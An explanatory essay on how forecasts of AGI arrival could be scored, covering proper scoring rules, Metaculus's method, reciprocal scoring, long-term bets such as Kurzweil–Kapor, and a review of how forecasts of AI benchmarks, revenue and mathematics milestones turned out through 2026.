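The obvious scoring rule, which gives forecasters points equal to the probability they put on the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Someone who knows the die is fair believes a six has a 1 in 6 chance, or 17%. Reporting 17% earns 0.17 points for a six and 0.83 for any other face, an average of 0.72. Reporting 5% raises the average to 0.80, and reporting 0% raises it further.

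Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probability. One such rule is the squared penalty from the discussion of rounding, usually called the Brier score, which is $(q-o)^2$ for a stated probability $q$ and an outcome $o$ of 1 or 0. Reporting $q$ instead of one's true belief $p$ raises the expected penalty by $(q-p)^2$, so the expected penalty is lowest when $q = p$. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 receives a penalty of 0.49 if it arrives by then and 0.09 if it doesn't.

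The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same forecaster scores $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ if AGI arrives by 2030 and $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects a score of

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only when $q = p$, so this rule is proper too.

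The Brier and log scores differ most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If one person gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by a certain date, another gives it 0.1%, and it does arrive by then, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

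### Scoring a date

A forecast of a date is a whole curve. The simplest way to score it is to take the height of the forecaster's probability density, $f$, at the date $t$ when the event happened:

$$\text{log density score} = \ln f(t).$$

Two forecasters could both use lognormal curves with a median of 2040, one with the sigma of 1 used so far and the other with a sigma of 0.5, which makes the curve narrower. If AGI arrives after ten years, near the median, the narrow curve has a density of 0.064 per year and scores −2.8, while the wide one has a density of 0.038 and scores −3.3. If AGI takes forty years, far from the median, the narrow curve scores worse, at −6.1 against −5.2 for the wide one.

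The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative curve $F$. It compares $F$ with a step that is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge t]\big)^2\,dx.$$

The CRPS is measured in years, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 and 2050 a 50% chance each, and AGI arrives in 2040. The forecaster's cumulative probability is off by one half throughout those twenty years, so the score is $20 \times 0.5^2$, or 5 years. Someone who was certain of 2045 gets the same score, because the CRPS for a single certain date is the error in years.

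CRPS gives credit for near misses, and the density score doesn't. If AGI arrives at the start of 2040, a forecaster who spread all their probability evenly over 2041–2045 and one who spread it evenly over 2091–2095 both get a density score of minus infinity, because neither gave 2040 any chance. Their CRPS values are about 3 and 53 years. Metaculus kept the density score after its users split over which kind of rule they preferred. Many found it odd to ignore near misses, but many also found whole-curve scores such as CRPS unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks.

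CRPS also has trouble with forecasts that give some probability to AGI never arriving. If a forecaster's curve levels off at 80%, it stays at least 0.2 below the step after AGI arrives, which adds at least 0.04 years to the penalty every year, without end. The organiser therefore has to choose a last year for scoring, and the choice affects the result. If AGI arrives in 2040 and scoring stops at the end of 2199, the 20% assigned to "never" adds at least 6.4 years to the penalty.

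### How Metaculus does it

On date questions, Metaculus measures the density on a scale where a flat forecast across the whole permitted range has a height of about 1. It adds 0.01 to everyone's curve, so that nobody can score minus infinity, and then compares the forecast with the flat one. In the version of the formula that Metaculus published in 2024, the score at any moment is

$$100 \times \frac{\ln f(t) - \ln b}{2}.$$

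The baseline $b$ is 1 if the range is closed at both ends, 0.95 if one end is open and 0.9 if both are, because the flat forecast puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end. A curve with a height of 3 at the right date scores about 57 on a question with one open end.

If the event falls outside the range, there is no density to read off, so Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction that the date would be beyond the limit. In mid-2025, its forecasters gave general AI a 1.4% chance of arriving after 2199. If it hasn't arrived by then, the log score for that forecast will be $\ln 0.014$, or −4.3, compared with −1.6 for someone who had given later dates a 20% chance.

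Metaculus also averages each person's score over the life of the question, and counts the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero. The zeros can seem unfair to people who were right, but they discourage forecasters from exaggerating early on. "AGI before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end, so without the zeros a forecaster could gain by saying 99% at first and lowering the figure later. Metaculus illustrates this with a worker who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the zeros, honest forecasts earn an average of 36 points and starting at 99% earns 68. With the zeros, honest forecasts earn 56 and starting at 99% earns 48.

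The drawback is that forecasters earn very little if AGI arrives early. If a question ran from 2020 to the end of 2199 and AGI arrived at the start of 2036, 164 of the 180 years would count as zero. A forecaster who had a score of 100 throughout the first 16 years would finish with about 9.

### Marks for an event that hasn't happened

A forecaster can get a mark before AGI arrives. Suppose A gave it a 30% chance by the end of a certain year, B gave it 5%, and the year passes without it. A had given this outcome 70% and B 95%, so the evidence favours B by

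$$\frac{0.95}{0.70} \approx 1.4 \text{ to } 1.$$

The log score makes the same comparison, since the gap between $\ln 0.95$ and $\ln 0.70$ is the logarithm of that ratio. The evidence is weak, so someone who had trusted A and B equally should now put only about 58% on B being the better guide.

AGI's arrival can reverse B's lead. If AGI arrives the next year, and A had given that year 10% and B 2%, the evidence then favours A by 5 to 1. That ratio already accounts for B's earlier lead.

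A year without AGI is only weak evidence for one forecast over another. If one forecaster gives AGI a constant 7% chance a year and another gives it 1%, each year without AGI favours the second by 1.06 to 1, and it takes 37 such years to reach 10 to 1. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the forecaster who expects it latest has the best score. A person who said "never" in 1956 would have had a perfect log score every year since, but it would drop to minus infinity the day AGI arrived.

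The periods covered by successive deadlines also overlap. If someone gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 15% by 2026 and 20% by 2027, then they gave an 80% chance to the single outcome that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. Multiplying 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 would count the first two years more than once.

### Why one date can't show calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many events, but AGI will arrive once or not at all. If someone gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%, even if the forecaster is well calibrated. Asking a thousand people for forecasts doesn't help, because they are all predicting the same event.

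People also have to agree on whether human-level AI has arrived. A forecast that gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 gets a Brier penalty of 0.49 from anyone who accepts Huang's claim that AGI has arrived, and 0.09 from anyone who doesn't.

Many forecasters give only a median, which is nearly useless for scoring. A forecast of "50% by 2040" gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2040, and "50% by 2100" gets the same penalty whether or not it arrives by 2100. Once AGI arrives, we could compare the two medians by their distance from the true date, but we still wouldn't know how sure the forecasters were. According to niplav, a blogger on forecasting, information about the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general is "basically non-existent", partly because people state the forecasts too vaguely to judge.

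Without a track record, it is hard to know how much to trust AI researchers, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

### Nearer milestones and later forecasts

A forecaster can build a record by predicting things that will be known sooner, such as an AI's score on a particular test by a particular year. This produces dozens of outcomes within a few years, enough to check calibration. But someone who predicts test scores well may still be bad at judging what those scores imply about AGI.

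A bet by the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu shows the problem. They bet that at most one of a list of AI milestones would occur by the end of 2025. Before the deadline, one of them wrote on Manifold's page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very likely lose, for two reasons. His timelines had been too long, and he hadn't noticed that existing trends would reach the milestones unless progress slowed a lot. Only the first reason counts against his views on AGI. Milestones would be more informative if forecasters said in advance how each one would change their AGI forecast. Someone who gives a milestone an 80% chance if AGI is coming by 2035, and 40% if it isn't, has committed to doubling their odds on AGI by 2035 if the milestone occurs.

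Another approach scores a forecast against a later forecast instead of the outcome. Suppose that in 2026 forecaster A gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040 and forecaster B gives it 60%, and that in 2030 a respected group gives it 45%. The squared differences from the group's forecast are 0.0625 for A and 0.0225 for B, so B scores better. This method would reward honesty if the later group's forecast matched, on average, what a well-informed person in 2026 should expect it to be.

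The recent record suggests that scoring a forecast against later forecasts can be misleading. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI was more than two years earlier than his own forecast that December, but it is close to the AI Futures Project's forecasts from November 2026. An organiser who scored people in December 2025 would have rewarded those who predicted a change of opinion that lasted only a few months.

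### Forecasting each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, score forecasts without using the outcome. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared difference between that prediction and the actual median. If everyone expects the other team to try to forecast the event accurately, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

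Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and all three expect such work to lead to the same number, only 500 million wins the prize.

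Reciprocal scoring has done well when the answers could be checked. In a randomised experiment, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third that had no incentive for accuracy.

Two of the method's safeguards are weaker for AGI forecasts. The first is meant to guard against bias. Forecasters who expect the other team to be too sceptical do best by reporting a sceptical number themselves, whatever they believe. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from people with strong track records, but superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical questions and then underestimated AI progress.

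The other concerns private information, which a forecaster should ignore if the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues rely on large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it concerns an unreleased model inside an AI company. If each outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning about the model, the team misses it 95% of the time, and the one forecaster who knows has a reason to leave it out of the forecast.

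### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast in turn. After each forecast the market ends with some probability, and nearly everyone's payment then depends on the final forecast, $r$:

$$r \ln q + (1-r)\ln(1-q).$$

This is the expected log score of a forecast $q$ if the true probability were $r$. If the market ends at $r$ = 40%, someone who said 30% scores −0.70 and someone who said 10% scores −0.98. The last forecaster can draw on their own information and everything earlier forecasters revealed, so $r$ should be the best estimate of the true probability that the group can produce.

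A prediction market's forecast can't be better than the information its traders rely on. If they all rely on the same misleading survey, the market will end near the survey's figure and reward the traders who copied it.

The result also doesn't carry over to ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value, because a share is worth only what the last traders will pay for it. Researchers once settled a market this way when the scientific replications it was forecasting took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders believed they were betting on the replications, so its accuracy isn't evidence that self-settling markets work.

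### Kurzweil against Kapor

A public bet is settled by the actual outcome, and both sides have to agree on what would count. In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview, which makes 24 hours in all. The computer has to pass in two ways:

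- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

A three-member committee chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third. If either man becomes unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, so the bet can continue after both men die. Kurzweil or a committee member can call an early session by paying for it, and the final one is due in 2029.

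Ray Kurzweil's 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor was still open in October 2025. That month, the forecast on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, was 85%. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given Kurzweil a 60% chance.

Meanwhile, AI had passed easier versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects to such short tests and notes that a perfect imitation should win only half the time. A machine that people choose more often than a real person has probably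 exploited their idea of what a human sounds like. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there are various Turing-like tests but no single one to pass. Without written rules, Kurzweil and Kapor could now disagree about who had won.

The rules determine who wins the bet, but not whose reasoning was right. In the essays on the page for *Bet 1* (2002), Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the human brain and copy its methods, then have the machine read all human literature. Kapor answered that reading wouldn't be enough, because people learn mostly from physical experience, which they never fully write down. If a language model wins the bet for Kurzweil, it will have learned largely from text, as he predicted, but without the brain scans. The bet also specifies no probabilities, so Kurzweil would get the same result whether he was 55% or 95% sure.

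Like long-dated market contracts, such bets also tie up money that could earn a return elsewhere. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern argues that Long Bets, the foundation's betting site, works badly as a prediction market, partly because of this lost return.

### When the winnings may be worthless

A bet with odds seems to reveal a probability. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner that American output per person would grow explosively by the end of 2033. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year before. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and the population figure must include only humans. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against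 $240,000, and the terms give the implied probability as 20%.

That figure assumes a dollar is worth as much to the bettors after an AI boom as without one. Suppose instead that it is worth only a fraction $v$ as much, because everyone is far richer. At 4 to 1, a believer who gives fast growth a probability $p$ gains from the bet only if

$$4vp > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+4v}.$$

| Value of a dollar after the boom | Believer must be at least this sure |
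|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| A tenth | 71% |

Sceptics who value money in the same way should expect to gain from the bet if their probability of AGI is below the same threshold, since losing $40,000 would hurt Moll less in a world that had become rich. If money is worth a quarter as much in that world, the bet makes sense for a believer who puts the chance of AGI at 55% and a sceptic who puts it at 45%, although the odds imply 20%. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but not for money mattering less to people who have plenty. For someone who expects AGI to kill everyone or make money meaningless, $v$ is zero and no odds are good enough, so refusing to bet is no sign that they doubt their forecast.

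The sceptic could pay first, so that the believer could spend the winnings while money still mattered. The believer would take, say, $10,000 now and repay a larger sum in 2034 if AGI hadn't arrived. But the sceptic would have to trust the believer to save enough for the repayment, even though the believer expects the world to change completely. MacAskill and Moll's bet also has no money set aside and relies on the bettors' reputations.

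### A forecast that could be scored

All of these substitutes still require a clearly stated forecast. The imaginary forecast below follows the lognormal curve with a 20% chance of "never", and its years are rounded. Its first log score could come at the end of 2030, and would be −0.11 if the event hasn't happened by then or −2.30 if it has.

> This forecast was made on 5 December 2026. The event happens when an AI system on public sale completes at least 450 of 500 remote-work projects to a professional standard, for no more than the original workers charged. Ana, Ben and Chloe will draw the projects at random from work that clients bought in 2025, and keep them secret. They will run the test every January and decide by majority, and each has named a successor. The chance of the event is 10% by the end of 2030, 25% by the end of 2035, 50% by the end of 2045 and 75% by the end of 2091. The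 chance that no system passes by the end of 2200, which counts as "never", is 20%. These figures allow for wars, bans and catastrophes.

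## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out so far

People can check a forecast of a test score or a company's revenue without agreeing on what AGI is. Forecasters have made many such predictions since 2016, and enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

The organisers of the 2022 tournament, in which Bostrom was to judge whether AGI exists, now have outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

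| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

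Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. But we can't multiply the ratios from all four rows as if they were independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four results. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong on all four.

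Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, carbon capture and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on other topics. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

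Contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 had similar results. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, the superforecasters by the widest margin. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

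Forecasters haven't always been too cautious, though. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

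### What 421 people expected of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results with the two organisations that had run the survey.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
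|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
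| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents forecast too high on SWE-Bench Verified and on public concern. Some had argued that AI companies trained models specifically to do well on SWE-Bench, and that scores tend to reach the maximum once they start climbing steeply. Epoch's reviewer thought these were good arguments and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. Respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous.

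The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Starting from the true rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, that would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure of, and only 58% of those ranges contained the revenue figure. Averaged over all seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated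 forecasts.

Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They tended to predict higher benchmark scores, for instance on FrontierMath, than those who expected HLMI later. The later group was slightly more accurate on the five benchmarks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Faster than the panel expected

FrontierMath scores rose much faster in 2026 than forecast. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists had been more cautious than Todd. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

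Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems solved, as going from 10% to 20% does. Near the top of the scale, where scores can't keep doubling, odds are a better measure. A score of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so the odds rose about 33-fold in the 13 months to the end of 2025. If they had kept growing at that rate for nine more months, they would have reached

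$$\frac{2}{3}\times 33^{\,9/13} \approx 7.5,$$

which is a score of 88%. A straight line through the same two percentages gives only 66%. It is easy to pick the better curve after the event, of course, and in August 2025 nobody knew the year-end score.

Panellists also underestimated the pace of progress on METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026 they forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

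The expert median of 3.4 hours for the end of December implied a doubling time of about seven months, since rising from 1.5 hours on 20 April would take 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months. Kokotajlo was using a doubling time of four months at the time, which would have given 6.4 hours by the same date. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, is another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast, but he says that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

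Forecasters also underestimated revenue again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought far too fast, underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. On most other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. Todd cites an August 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 70–90% of that pace, superintelligence would take 36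 to 46 months and arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the estimate covers only the period before AI automates research in the scenario and progress speeds up sharply, so it doesn't show that this acceleration will happen.

### A thirty-year forecast overtaken in two

Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Each of those problems carries a $1 million prize. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. On 20 November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 as their example of a result whose date nobody could sensibly predict. *Quantifying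 the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, and counts dozens of other open problems solved within a few months.

The researchers had expected to wait 30 years, but it took less than two. If the wait had followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years and a sigma of 1, the chance of success within two years would have been 0.3%.

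The 2054 date was already odd when the researchers gave it, because the forecast for HLMI in the same survey was 2042. Machines that do every task better than people should also be better at proving theorems. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, and a machine could be better than all of them and still need time. But twelve years is a long time for such a machine, and the respondents probably didn't compare the two answers.

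LEAP's experts came closer than the surveyed researchers, but their forecasts were still far too late. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance. He said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year or so, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

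At least one person was too early even here. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his log score is $\ln 0.4$, or −0.92. Todd's 7% scores $\ln 0.07$, or −2.66. The two men answered different questions, but McLaughlin's score is better because he left a 40% chance of being wrong.

### Forecasts that came too early

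Company leaders and enthusiasts have made most of the predictions that overestimated how fast AI would progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on LessWrong, grades a collection of them.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Amodei: AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" |
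| Victor Taelin, a programmer: his company will have AI that proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | False |
| A commentator on X: an AI agent, Manus, replacing half of white-collar jobs after six months' improvement | Late 2025 | False |
| Another commentator: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test in many subjects | End of 2025 | False (37.2%) |

The reviewer points out that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from AI, so the collection was likely to contain more overestimates than underestimates. But it also includes Marcus, who correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a fixed list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

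Todd judges the company leaders more kindly. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The two reviewers use different measures. Under yes-or-no scoring, a prediction that comes true six months late is as wrong as one that comes true thirty years late. Measured in years, as with the CRPS, its error is half a year, while the researchers' error on mathematics was 28 years. But Todd's rule works only for claims that have since come true. Manus has not taken over half of white-collar jobs, so nobody can yet say how late that claim will be, if it ever comes true.

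Some leaders have also made forecasts with complete certainty. In 2025 David Patterson said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, defining AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, his log score will be minus infinity.

The State of AI Report, whose latest predictions include "AGI 2027", has a longer and more mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Only two of the ten forecasts from 2025 were full hits, which lowered the rate of full hits to 48% from the 53% that the team reported in July.

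Its writers say their misses were mostly wrong about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. Chips didn't become central to American export controls until 2022. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which also came true too late to count. At least one prediction got the direction wrong. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion.

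The three misses from 2025 were about how people would use AI or respond to it. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), no major retailer was shown to make 5% of its online sales through AI agents, no AI-generated video game topped the ratings on the streaming site Twitch, and no country adopted "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy doctrine. The report's forecasts were too early in the same year that LEAP's were too late, mainly because the two groups predicted different things.

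### Who chose the questions and who graded the answers

A forecaster can get a good record by choosing safe questions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. In many of them, he predicted that something would not happen, such as the arrival of AGI. Most striking events don't happen in any given year, which is also why the no-change rule did so well in the 2022 tournament. By contrast, the State of AI Report mostly predicts unlikely events, so its 48% hit rate could be impressive, but it gives no probabilities that would let readers check.

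Marcus, Todd, the AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report all graded their own forecasts. The State of AI Report warns readers to treat its partial hits "with appropriate suspicion" and publishes a reason for every verdict. Some verdicts needed a lot of judgement. For instance, it graded its forecast that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery as only a partial hit, because people didn't broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were.

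The 2022 tournament provides the strongest evidence of these because its organisers graded other people's forecasts on questions they had fixed three years earlier. Epoch's review is nearly as strong, but its survey was slanted in both its respondents and its questions. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them thought HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research.

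Reviews that judge forecasts by benchmarks are more likely to find that forecasters underestimated AI, because people design benchmarks around tasks that AI can't yet do but might soon, and companies then work to raise their scores. But Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by late 2026, and he says it has had none. A review that gave those forecasts the same weight as forecasts about FrontierMath would find only that almost everyone underestimated what AI could do on tests and how much its makers would earn.

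### From test scores to AGI dates

The argument for moving AGI dates earlier is that the forecasters who gave late dates for AGI also expected AI to reach certain test scores years later than it did, so their AGI dates are probably too late for the same reason. The superforecasters of 2022 gave the latest AGI dates and underestimated benchmark scores the most, while Epoch's respondents gave a median of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on most benchmarks.

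Estimating how far the dates should move is much harder. AI solved a major mathematics problem in about a fifteenth of the time the researchers expected. If their 18-year forecast for HLMI had been too long by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in early 2026. It did not, because machines still can't do every physical task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' other forecasts may therefore be off by less than their mathematics forecast.

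People who keep their later dates reply that benchmarks measure AGI poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the tasks behind METR's time horizons don't involve incomplete information, limited resources or coordination with others, which are common in real work. It adds that experts disagree about whether AI's gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on a system with millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do that research.

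This is the main disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch, Erdil's dates are later because he thinks benchmark gains say less about AGI, and he doesn't necessarily expect the gains themselves to be slower. Suppose two people each give AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and then see FrontierMath scores reach 94%. The first thinks such a score was four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The second thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely. Their odds of 3 to 7 become

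$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 4 = \tfrac{12}{7} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{3}{7}\times 1.2 = \tfrac{3.6}{7},$$

or probabilities of 63% and 34%. They agree about the score and may both have been surprised by it, but only one of them has much reason to change their date.

The track records give some support to the second person. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a median date of 2061 for HLMI, and Asterisk found their milestone forecasts about right after seven years. Epoch's respondents gave a median date 31 years earlier, and their forecasts over one year were also about right. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 were not clearly more or less accurate than Epoch's other respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that accuracy on short-range questions in its tournament was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks.

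Revenue is harder to dismiss than test scores, because customers pay for work they find useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as those who expect it late predict. Epoch's reviewer largely agrees but thinks revenue may be an exception, since it grew faster than either side expected. In 2025 Erdil wrote that extrapolating the growth in AI revenue implied that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, but he gave that outcome only about a 30% chance because he expected growth to slow. A year of faster growth than forecasters expected gives him a reason to raise that figure, whatever he thinks of FrontierMath, but only a limited one, because revenue can grow very fast while it is still a small share of what the world pays for work.

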